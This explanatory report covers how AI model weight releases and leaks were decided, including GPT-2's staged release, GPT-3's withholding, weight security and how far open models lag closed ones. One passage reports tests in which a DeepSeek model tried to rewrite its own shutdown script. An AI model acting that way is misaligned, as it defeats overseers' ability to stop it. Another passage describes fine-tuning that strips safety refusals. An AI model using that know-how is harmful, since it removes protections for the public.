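# How major releases and leaks of AI model weights were decided

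## What is a weight release, and what counts as deciding one?

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers it learns in training. A language model uses them to calculate its answer to a prompt. Training adjusts the weights over a huge number of examples until the outputs are roughly what the developer wants. The trained weights are stored in files that can be copied like any others. A weight release is the publication of those files. It makes the model open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the weights, even if the licence restricts how they can be used.

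Developers have argued over whether to publish model weights since at least 2019, when the American company OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, smallest version first. In December 2026 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer committed to open weights, set conditions on publishing its most capable future models, as ChinaTechNews reported in *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Between those dates, companies deliberately published the weights of many models. In a few other cases, someone without the authority to release a model's weights made them public.

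### What the holder of the weights can do

Most people use AI through hosted access, in which the developer runs the model on its own servers. Users send text through a website, an app or an API (a way for one program to send requests to another) and get answers back, but they never receive the weights. The developer can monitor and filter the traffic and close accounts.

None of that applies to someone who has the files. In a July 2024 report, NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, described the consequences. The holder can run the model on their own machine or a rented one, so nothing they type reaches the developer. A hospital with confidential records may want this, but it also prevents the developer from monitoring for misuse. The holder can also change the model by shrinking it, merging it with others or fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples),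 which takes far less money and skill than training a model from scratch. They can also give copies to anyone.

Fine-tuning is also how people remove a model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid that training. Techniques for making a model forget dangerous knowledge have not held up much better. Researchers defeated some of the best by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Filters that run on the developer's servers aren't included in the download. Tests by the safety organisation Concordia AI suggest how much such filters can matter. According to ChinaTechNews, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12%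 of the time with them.

Hosted access still does not prevent all misuse. Users can prompt a model into giving answers it should refuse, and where a company offers fine-tuning through its API, they can use it to weaken the refusals. People who have the weights face limits too, because the largest models need hardware that few individuals own. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the most capable open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, but they add that one skilled team can remove the safeguards and upload the altered model for everyone else.

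Weights are worth stealing because whoever obtains them avoids the cost of training the model and pays only to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

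### From withheld to fully open

Developers have more choices than making a model open or closed, though models are commonly described as one or the other. Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) arranged the choices along a line, and other papers, including *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), adopted the arrangement.

Release options range from withholding a model to making it fully open. Nobody outside the developer can use a withheld model, and outsiders may not even know it exists. Hosted access lets people use a model without receiving its weights. Solaiman lists a simple web page and an API as separate points within hosted access, because an API gives researchers more to work with. Under gated access, the developer gives the weights only to approved applicants, typically academics. An open-weight release makes the weights public, and a fully open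 release also includes the training data, code and documentation. Most of the well-known models that people describe as "open source" are open-weight only.

In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps, by model size or by group of users, and reviews the results of each step before taking the next. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai instead had vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access and offered an API, and released the weights last. At each step OpenAI released weights it could not recall, whereas Z.ai could have stopped at any point before the last step and kept its weights private.

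A leak makes a model open-weight at once, whatever level of access it had before. The image generator Stable Diffusion had been in hosted access for 12 days when its weights leaked. A leaked model isn't fully open, since the training data and code usually don't leak with the weights, and the developer hasn't given permission to use it. Someone who doesn't care about permission can use the weights as if they had been published. Gated models are the most exposed to leaks because the developer has already handed over the files. Solaiman judged gating unreliable as a technical barrier because researchers share things with colleagues and a developer can't see them do it. She still thought it had some value as an obstacle.

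### Why publication is irreversible

A developer can release a closed model's weights whenever it likes, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that released weights cannot be recalled. Taking the files off Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, doesn't remove the copies that people have already downloaded, and those people can pass them on by other means. The French company Mistral published its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers send pieces of a file to one another, so there was no central server to switch off.

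The developer keeps some influence over a model after publishing its weights. Large and heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, and NTIA observed that legal takedown requests are more likely to succeed there than against a small model on somebody's laptop. The developer may therefore be able to make a published model less convenient to use, but it can't know that every copy is gone. It also can't fix a flaw for all users at once, as a company that hosts a model can, because users of downloaded weights have to choose to install the new version.

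This makes the review before publication especially important, but that is also when the least evidence exists. NTIA pointed out that most research on what these models can do uses models that have already been released. Proof that a developer should have withheld a model may therefore emerge only after it is too late to do so.

### Who can release a model

Three groups of people matter for any given model, and discussions of release often run them together.

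Formal authority is the recognised right to approve or refuse a release, and it may lie with a chief executive, a board or a committee. DeepSeek's new policy, for example, requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for publishing its weights. If a model matches or beats the strongest open-weight rival in a risk area, an ethics committee of at least seven members must agree to publication. Effective authority is the power to settle the matter in practice, and someone without formal authority may hold it. DeepSeek draws its committee from its own management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, with outside experts only by invitation. Readers cannot tell from a policy document whether such a committee could refuse a founder who badly wanted a release.

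A second group has unilateral capability, meaning that its members can in practice make the weights public without anyone else's consent. This group can be large. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who led the RAND study, estimated that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the companies he thought took security most seriously. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that building a large model takes many teams, and that much of their work requires access.

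Some people who hold a model's weights work outside the company that developed it. OpenAI stated in 2023 that it shared the weights of its unreleased models only with its partner Microsoft, as quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Even that strict policy adds a second company's staff to the possible holders. Other developers have given copies to outside testers, researchers or early customers. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) warns that each additional holder makes a leak more likely and its source harder to trace. An intruder who gets into the network also becomes a holder.

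However, people who can use the weights at work cannot always take them. Nevo's team recommended systems that let engineers run any code they like on the weights but limit the output, for instance to 100 bits per second. The largest models of the time took up terabytes, and copying out a single terabyte at that rate would take about 2,500 years. The number of people who could take the weights therefore depends on how a developer builds its systems as much as on how many people it employs.

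The third group consists of outsiders capable of replication, meaning they could train a comparable model themselves. They don't need anyone's permission or files, but they do need computing power, data and know-how. The know-how is hard to contain because, as RAND researchers who studied its security noted, it can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, unlike weights.

Many more people may be able to publish a model's weights than are authorized to. Suppose that at an invented company, Harrow Labs, only the chief executive may approve a release, and she has no login to the servers where the weights are stored. Sixty Harrow engineers can copy the files, as can five technicians at the firm that rents Harrow its computers. Harrow has also sent the weights to 135 university researchers, who have promised not to share them. In total, 200 people could publish the weights without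 the chief executive's approval. Four rival companies could also train a similar model within a year, which could make Harrow's decision pointless.

Each of these numbers can change without the others. If Harrow gives the researchers hosted access from the start, the number of people who could leak the weights falls from 200 to 65, but the rivals are no further behind. If it publishes a detailed paper on its training methods, the 200 doesn't change, but the four rivals may become ten. Requiring a unanimous board vote instead of the chief executive's approval alone makes an official release harder but doesn't make a leak any harder, because any one of the 200 could still leak the weights.

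### Five questions for each case

The question of who decided can therefore have several answers. One person signs the approval, but another may have won the argument that led to it. In a leak, whoever uploaded the files made the decision, but the people who chose how many copies to hand out, and to whom, had already made part of it. Nevo said Meta had been giving LLaMA, which leaked in 2023, to "pretty much anyone who asked nicely".

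Asking five things of every case keeps these answers apart:

- Who proposed the release?
- Who objected?
- Who settled it?
- Who could have acted alone?
- What followed?

The fourth question has an answer even when nothing leaked, but it's usually the hardest to find, because companies rarely publish lists of who can read their weights. The fifth question needs a comparison. Harm done with a published model counts against the release only so far as people could not have done it with the models and tools they already had. The literature calls this marginal risk. Restrictions need the same comparison, because holding a model back for a year achieves little if an equivalent appears after a month.

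### The quality of the evidence

Almost everything known about these decisions comes from people with a stake in them. Companies publish blog posts and policies, executives give interviews, and reporters rely on sources who are willing to talk. Court filings can be better because they reveal messages that weren't written for the public, though lawyers choose which ones to quote. Former employees supply much of the detail about internal disputes. They are freer to speak than those who stayed, and someone who left after losing an argument has more reason to describe it than the colleague who won. A release may therefore have faced many objections even if none are on record.

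Security practices are especially unclear. RAND interviewed 32 experts for its study, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, and some chose to remain anonymous. Nevo would not discuss any particular company, so his figure of "hundreds of people" is an informed impression from 2024 that nobody can link to a named developer. Practices may have tightened since.

Accounts of the same event can also differ with the commercial interests of the people giving them. Tse and colleagues present the staged release of GLM-5.3 as a good example, and three of the eight contributors to their framework work for Z.ai, which made the model. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, argued in a September 2026 report that GLM-5.3 poses a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Both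 assessments may be right. The framework gives the order of Z.ai's steps but doesn't identify anyone who approved them.

Even a written release policy can soon become unavailable. DeepSeek posted its release rules on 3 December 2026. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), reports that they had disappeared from the company's website by the next day. Guancha's reporters worked from copies that social media users had saved. On 5 December, ChinaTechNews described the policy in detail without mentioning that it had disappeared.

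## Why did OpenAI release GPT-2 in stages?

OpenAI developed the language model GPT-2 in 2018 and announced it on 14 February 2019. The company trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet, and found that it could continue almost any opening passage in plausible prose. Given two sentences about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued the story with a fictional biologist from the University of La Paz. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, over ten times as many as OpenAI's previous language model.

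GPT-2's writing was poor by later standards. Fortune (2025) wrote that anything longer than a few paragraphs often turned into gibberish. OpenAI warned in 2019 that a good sample usually took a few tries, and that the model's text sometimes described fires burning under water.

OpenAI at first published only the smallest of GPT-2's four versions, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the training code and dataset. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people could use such models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", for example in fake news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing. OpenAI knew that other researchers could build and publish an equivalent, but it hoped to limit how many would do so initially and to give the field time to discuss the implications.

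In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, without mentioning stages. It first used the term "staged release" in May, when it published the second model and explained that people needed time to study each version before a larger one came out.

### Four releases in nine months

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Main reasons for the step |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with a small model while OpenAI withheld the larger ones |
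| May | 355 million | The risk was well below that of the full model, and many groups could already train something similar |
| 20 August | 774 million | OpenAI had found no malicious use and several beneficial uses |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Researchers could use the model to study detection, and other developers would have a complete example of a staged release |

OpenAI at first gave the sizes of the smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, so older accounts use those figures for the same models.

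In May the company listed other considerations, including how easily people could generate coherent text with each model size and how much demand there was for the models for beneficial uses. It did not explain how it weighed them.

The August decision is harder to follow, because OpenAI announced it alongside research that it said made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports that OpenAI went ahead because monitoring had found no attempts at misuse, while developers had used the smaller models to build useful things, such as tools that complete code and correct grammar.

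By November other groups had published models as large as GPT-2. OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its "original staged release plan" anyway, to give others a test case to learn from. But Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on interviews with OpenAI staff, reports that a senior employee admitted the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

### Who wanted to withhold the model

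The same employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, gave the fullest account of how the company came to withhold GPT-2. Staff tried the model as it improved during 2018, and some told Cameron not to release it before the US midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, Cameron generated fake news at an airport about Brexit and the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting. Cameron posted samples to colleagues, noting how many attempts each had taken, and they became much more worried.

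OpenAI had motives besides fear of misuse. Cameron described withholding as "a symbolic thing", and a member of the policy team agreed that it was partly symbolic. Cameron expected AI to advance quickly, and thought that if researchers didn't start changing their publication habits in 2019, they wouldn't be ready to change them five years later, when it would matter a great deal.

In January 2019, Google researchers published a post about a related model design and listed generating realistic, long articles among its exciting potential applications. Cameron and others at OpenAI concluded that competitors would soon discuss the same ability without mentioning its risks, so they wanted to speak first and frame the discussion.

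Neither OpenAI's announcements nor Shevlane's account of the lead-up names the person who gave final approval. The February post has seven authors: Alec Radford, Jeffrey Wu, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Miles Brundage and Ilya Sutskever. Clark headed the policy team. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, commented on a draft. The list of authors doesn't show who proposed the policy or whether any of them needed persuading. Cameron said that almost all release decisions at OpenAI started with lots of people playing with a model, which explains how the worry spread but not who made the final decision.

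The Decoder, summarising later reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, writes that Dario Amodei tried to minimise Brockman's influence over GPT-2 and GPT-3. Amodei evidently had a lot of say over the project, but this account doesn't explain the staged release. The reported dispute was about control of the research and may have had no bearing on publication.

There is also little on record about who could have published the weights on their own. OpenAI's announcements don't give the number of employees with access. In May, the company began sharing the two larger models with outside research partners. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019), OpenAI's own report on the process, some partners received the model under a legal agreement, while others could only generate text from it through a secure interface. For partners who received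 the model, OpenAI was relying on the agreement to prevent a leak.

### What OpenAI learned between releases

The extra time from a staged release is useful only if somebody uses it for research. In April 2019 a colleague alarmed Cameron by pointing out that the policy team had far too little research to make good decisions. By August OpenAI had four university partners. Cornell studied whether people believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon worked on bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting the model's text.

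Cornell's researchers first showed people news articles written by GPT-2 and real ones from the *New York Times*. In one group, 72% judged the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for the real ones. A person had picked some of the model's samples for the test, as someone running a disinformation campaign would. The result therefore applies to GPT-2 with a human editor and is weak evidence of what the model could do unattended.

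In a second Cornell survey, people gave text from the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI wrote that the small gain between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model. Most of the increase had come with the 774-million version, which OpenAI had already released in August. The scores also measure only how readers react to a text. In May, OpenAI had been concerned about how easily the full model produced coherent text, and two models can score alike even if one needs far more attempts.

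To build a detector, OpenAI fine-tuned RoBERTa, an existing language model, to tell the full GPT-2's output from the human-written web pages in GPT-2's training data. It detected about 95% of the generated text. A detector with 95% accuracy can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. If GPT-2 wrote 100 of a website's 10,000 posts, and the detector was right 95% of the time about both kinds, it would catch 95 of GPT-2's posts but also flag 495 written by people, so about five out of six flagged posts would be human-written. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. It did not think its detector was good enough to use alone, and recommended combining it with human judgment and metadata (information about a post other than its text). It published the detector anyway, accepting that this would also help people evade it.

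Middlebury's researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 models on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist Islamist and anarchist material, and the resulting models could write propaganda for each ideology. Automated detection was not very accurate on this text, though it could give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. The experiment is good evidence that extremists could adapt GPT-2, but it doesn't show that any had done so.

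Finally, OpenAI watched for misuse. It found people discussing GPT-2 as an aid to spam and phishing, but no code, documentation or actual cases. The company acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat. For most of the nine months, the public had only the smaller models, which OpenAI considered less dangerous. Finding little misuse of those was a reason to release a larger one, but it could not show whether the full model was safe.

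### What other developers did with the delay

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The company wrote that these conversations were awkward because they involved talking candidly about proprietary systems and because it was often unclear whom to contact. OpenAI had no authority over these groups and could only ask them to wait.

Several other companies also held back their models. Hugging Face, then a small company making a conversational AI, trained its own GPT-2 model and announced in May that it would not release a bigger one until OpenAI did. An employee told Shevlane that releasing it first would have been unfair to OpenAI, given how much Hugging Face had borrowed, and that the company expected OpenAI to release the model soon anyway. The Israeli company AI21 Labs also published only a smaller model, although it thought people were exaggerating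 the risk of fake news. The chipmaker NVIDIA trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and published the code without the weights, which Cameron attributed to fear of bad press.

In late May, a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a model like GPT-2 that specialised in writing fake news, along with detectors for its output. The team held back the largest version at first but published the training code. Any researcher could get the weights by emailing the lead author, Rowan Zellers, who vetted requests only by searching for the sender's name on Google. The team published the largest version in September, two months before OpenAI finished releasing GPT-2.

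In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it, starting from OpenAI's published code, which he estimated was 80% of what he needed. Google had given him computing time that he valued at $43,000. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he described training the model for about a week on a cluster of Google's AI chips that was more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used.

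Leahy assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. He emailed the company, and by the next day he was on a call with Clark and some of GPT-2's creators. Clark told him more about how people might misuse the model, using examples of Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy took the danger more seriously afterwards but still leaned towards publishing.

A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to build superintelligent AI safely, then gave Leahy a different argument. He said that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that far more dangerous systems were coming, and their developers would need to be able to work without others rushing them. This convinced Leahy at once. He did not want to become famous as the first person to break a norm of caution, so he kept his full-size model private.

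Leahy's decision to withhold his model kept little out of circulation. He had already published his code, and *Addendum*, his evaluation of the model, reported that it matched OpenAI's in most technical details but performed significantly worse. The case is better evidence of what can persuade a developer not to release a model. OpenAI had no way to stop Leahy, and he was persuaded by an argument about future norms rather than by OpenAI's own argument about misuse.

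On 22 August, two days after OpenAI's third release, Brown University graduate students Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published OpenGPT-2, a full-size replication with downloadable weights. Shevlane describes it as the first public model roughly equal to the largest GPT-2. It performed slightly worse than that model on most tests, but better than the version OpenAI had just published. The students had emailed GPT-2's creators for technical advice and received no reply. They had not contacted the policy team, so OpenAI lost what may have been its best chance to ask them to wait.

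Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, put the cost of one training run at about $50,000 of cloud computing. Gokaslan told Shevlane that the whole project used around $500,000 worth of free computing from Google because the students trained ten models, and the first turned out to be the best. He thought a patient person could do it for under $10,000. Neither student had worked on language models before, and they argued that if they could replicate GPT-2, so could an overwhelming number of other people.

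All of these public replications used Google's chips. Gokaslan believed Google wanted to show that large models were easiest to train on its hardware, and he recalled that Google staff asked the students to release their model quietly. Google had no say over GPT-2, but its donations helped determine how long OpenAI's restriction mattered. In September the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model, also trained on Google hardware, after consulting the non-profit Partnership on AI but not OpenAI's policy team. Shevlane estimates that the staged release delayed a malicious user's access to a comparable model by four to seven months.

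### The argument over publication norms

AI researchers in 2019 normally published everything they could, and many found OpenAI's decision absurd. One joked that GPT-2 must be dangerous because it had beaten the previous record on a standard test of word prediction by 0.8 points. The critics were partly right, since GPT-2's methods weren't new. But a model that does only slightly better on that test can still write much more convincing pages of text, and Shevlane considers the quality of GPT-2's writing novel.

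Others called the decision a publicity stunt. OpenAI had let journalists try the model before most researchers could, and it launched a for-profit division the month after the announcement. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* quotes a software engineer who took this as the real reason for withholding the weights. The interviews partly support the charge, since Cameron described wanting to make a symbolic gesture and to shape the debate before Google did. But according to the interviews, the model had also alarmed staff months before the announcement, and Cameron expected the reaction to be awful. OpenAI could have both wanted attention and believed its warning. As Shevlane points out, any lab that announces a dangerous new ability is also claiming credit for creating it, so outsiders can't easily tell caution from boasting.

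A more practical complaint was that withholding the model slowed work on defences. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting their own output, and that withholding the full version hindered this research more than it hindered replication. OpenAI's results partly support his claim, since its detector became more accurate and robust when trained on text from larger models.

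Researchers without the weights could still build detectors, because in May OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples from each version of GPT-2, including the full model, under each of its sampling settings. But they couldn't use the samples to study how fine-tuning changes the output, and OpenAI found that fine-tuning made detection harder. Only the partners could study that on the full model. The Grover team, meanwhile, built detectors within about two months without GPT-2's weights.

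Some of the replications resulted from the restrictions. Zellers's group had asked for access to GPT-2, and OpenAI offered only a demo of a smaller version, so the group built its own model. The Brown students had also wanted to study GPT-2 and couldn't get it. Wider gated access might have given both groups less reason to replicate the model, though at a greater risk of a leak.

OpenAI's main reply to its critics was that releasing GPT-2 in stages was practice for higher-stakes work. Clark told MIT Technology Review that if researchers ever built artificial general intelligence, they would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that somebody had to create those examples where none existed. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* also defended the decision, arguing that progress in AI was sustainable only if developers considered how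 people might misuse their models. Chip Huyen, an NVIDIA engineer, thought the staged release did little good for a model so easy to replicate, but might set a useful precedent.

The precedent had some influence. Hugging Face and AI21 Labs followed it in 2019, and Microsoft withheld the weights of a 17-billion-parameter model in early 2020, which Cameron attributed to concern about the risks of generated text. However, at a dinner that OpenAI and the Partnership on AI organised in March 2019, researchers and managers could not agree on whether companies should check their papers for malicious uses before publishing them. OpenAI did not repeat the staged release with GPT-3, which it offered through an API, and it did not publish the weights of another major language model until 2025.

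The rehearsal argument would justify withholding almost any model, however harmless, and the absence of misuse can't count against it, which weakens it as a defence of this particular decision. Clark reflected on the forecast in a 2024 essay, quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), writing that a person can be right about what will happen and still be unlikely to get the timing right. Willison noted that training a GPT-2-class model from scratch cost about $20 by then.

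## How long does withholding weights delay other developers?

OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, in May 2020 and began offering the model through an API two weeks later, but it never published the weights. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Another company trained a model at least as good within about seven months, but just over two years passed before anyone could freely download a model of similar size.

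OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering its models through an API instead of releasing the weights. Revenue from the API would help pay for its research. Small businesses could use an API, while the models were too expensive for most organisations other than large companies to run themselves. OpenAI could also cut off customers who misused the models. It reviewed customers' products before they went live and ended access for uses such as spam and harassment.

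All three reasons favoured the same choice, so it is hard to tell which one mattered most. Greg Brockman, Mira Murati and Peter Welinder wrote the announcement, which doesn't state who made the decision. In September, OpenAI (2020) announced that it had also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products.

### Who built open counterparts

| Model | Developer | Weights available | Parameters | Time after GPT-3 paper | Who could get the weights |
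|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | EleutherAI | June 2021 | 6 billion | 12 months | Anyone |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | February 2022 | 20 billion | 20 months | Anyone |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175 billion | 23 months | Approved applicants |
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | 176 billion | 25 months | Anyone, with limits on use |

EleutherAI was a group of volunteers who wanted to replicate GPT-3 and publish the result. Connor Leahy, one of its founders, had kept his replication of GPT-2 private in 2019. The group first used chips that Google lent to researchers for free. Its model GPT-J performed about as well as OpenAI's own 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, but Google's scheme didn't provide enough computing power to replicate the full-size GPT-3.

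CoreWeave, a young cloud computing company, then offered more computing power. Leahy told Shevlane that the volunteers agreed to test CoreWeave's hardware and work out what large models needed, and in return could train a model and release it for free. His account doesn't name anyone who had to approve the release. The resulting model, GPT-NeoX-20B, used about a third as much training computation as GPT-3 and performed worse. Sid Black, who did most of the work, thought EleutherAI might have fully replicated GPT-3 with more of CoreWeave's chips.

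Using its own computers, a core team of 11 people at Meta produced OPT-175B in 78 days as a deliberate replication of GPT-3. Meta argued that restricted access to such models was holding back research on their flaws, but it restricted access to OPT-175B's weights too. The Next Web's *Don't expect large language models like the next GPT to be democratized* quotes Meta's announcement, which limited the model to noncommercial research by applicants from academia, government, civil society and industry laboratories. Perhaps 1,000 people were eligible. Meta gave misuse as a reason in the announcement but didn't identify who chose the arrangement.

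BigScience was a research collaboration that Hugging Face started with two French public computing bodies. French research agencies gave it about €3 million worth of supercomputer time. Its members built BLOOM so that people outside a few companies could study a large model, so they decided before training it that they would release it. BigScience was not incorporated, and it is unclear who could have stopped the release. Hugging Face and the French agencies were probably best placed to stop it, because Hugging Face did much of the work and the agencies controlled the supercomputer. BLOOM's licence forbade certain uses, such as giving medical advice, but did nothing to stop someone who ignored it.

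OPT-175B matched GPT-3's size, but some researchers found it notably worse at useful tasks. In November 2022, two and a half years after the GPT-3 paper, probably no freely downloadable model was clearly better than GPT-3.

### Why competitors caught up sooner than the public

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, finished training its Gopher model in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Gopher beat the best earlier language models, including GPT-3, on 81% of the tasks DeepMind compared. The actual gap between the two models was probably slightly longer than seven months, because OpenAI had probably finished GPT-3 several months before announcing it. A senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the company had held back the GPT-3 paper.

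By September 2022 developers had announced 12 other models comparable to GPT-3. Nine were available only through an API or not at all, two required an application for the weights, and only BLOOM was free for anyone to download. Most of the companies that could have released such weights publicly had the same commercial reasons as OpenAI to withhold them.

People without a large company's resources could not easily build a model like GPT-3. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, was 85% confident that no university, very small company or independent group had built one alone. GPT-3's final training run probably cost about $12 million, compared with about $50,000 for the Brown students' replication of GPT-2. But Rethink Priorities estimated that hundreds to thousands of people could run such a model if they had the weights. Withholding GPT-3's weights therefore made the most difference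 to people who could afford to run a large model but not to train one.

### How to measure a delay

Counting parameters is a simple but misleading way to compare models. Huawei and its partners built a model with 207 billion parameters, more than GPT-3, but trained it with about a sixth as much computation, and it was almost certainly weaker. Conversely, DeepMind's 2022 research on efficient training implied that a model with only 15 billion parameters could match GPT-3 if trained on more text.

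Most recent estimates compare scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the date an open model's weights became public with the date the first closed model scoring at least as high became publicly available. It uses an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, because the index puts models from different years on one scale.

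Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows how the dates work:

- **1 September 2026:** Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach Kimi's eventual score of 337.
- **23 October:** Moonshot offered Kimi through its API, 52 days later.
- **4 November:** Moonshot published the weights, making the lag at release 64 days.
- **3 December:** Kimi was still the best open-weight model, and Fable 5.1's score was now 93 days old.

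Raschka's estimate of about three months is the 93-day figure, which grows by one day each day until someone publishes a better open model. The 64-day figure is more useful for judging what withholding achieved, because if Anthropic had published Fable 5.1's weights on its release date, the public could have downloaded a model of that standard 64 days earlier. Neither figure includes any time that Anthropic had the model before releasing it.

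The answer for a given model can depend on the index. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports another Artificial Analysis score, on which Kimi was already ahead of Fable 5.1, 55 to 53.

Estimates disagree more about older models. Raschka put Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, and OpenAI had released GPT-4o 71 days earlier. But SemiAnalysis, a research firm, used a different mix of tests and found that no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 that December. By these estimates, the public waited either ten weeks or seven months for an open model as good as GPT-4o.

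The delay is hard to measure partly because capability scores are imprecise. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score and gives an uncertainty range for each model. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored about 152, with a range from 148 to 159. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 and its GPT-5.5 scored 158. Both scores are within Kimi's range, although OpenAI released the two models more than eight months apart.

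Models can also score higher on public benchmarks because developers trained for them deliberately or because the questions ended up in the training data. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones. The gap on private benchmarks is probably closer to what a user would notice on tasks that are new to the model.

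Another approach is to compare the length of the tasks that models can complete. The evaluation organisation METR times how long skilled people need for each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Using METR's data, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The task length that closed models could handle was doubling every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag meant that the best closed model could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open model could (2^(4.4/5.5)).

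Even these tasks are better defined than most jobs. In a small trial, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The best closed models did well on coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks. The results can't be converted into a delay in months, but they are a reason to doubt the shortest estimates.

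### The gap in cybersecurity

In October 2026, Barry gave a longer lag in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI had compared models on a version of its index that uses only cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

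Raschka's three-month estimate differs from Epoch AI's because Raschka measured general ability and because his leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did not have public weights when Epoch AI made its estimate. The two figures therefore aren't evidence that the gap halved between October and December.

Open models seem to be further behind in cybersecurity than they are overall. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the overall gap at an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months between January and May 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a gap of four to seven months on cyber tests in July 2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

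### What shortens and lengthens the delay

Withholding weights does little to slow competitors if the developer publishes its methods. OpenAI's paper disclosed the settings that controlled GPT-3's training, which developers otherwise have to find through trial runs. EleutherAI copied them. Knowing the settings probably saved a replicator about 8% of its computing costs, though the figure could be anywhere from 1% to 20%. OpenAI kept its training code private, which probably delayed EleutherAI by about two months but Meta by only about two weeks, because Meta had more engineers. EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience all used later versions of the training code that NVIDIA had published in 2019.

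The paper also showed that a developer could get striking new abilities largely by using more computing power and data. Some researchers told Shevlane that this made publishing the paper riskier than releasing the weights would have been. Public excitement grew after API users posted demonstrations on Twitter, so API access may also have encouraged rivals.

People also carry knowledge between companies. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, and recalled that DeepMind began scaling up its language models soon after he arrived. He said GPT-3 later gave the work "an organizational push". His account doesn't show that he brought any of OpenAI's secrets with him, but a researcher who has seen an approach work can recommend it without copying any files.

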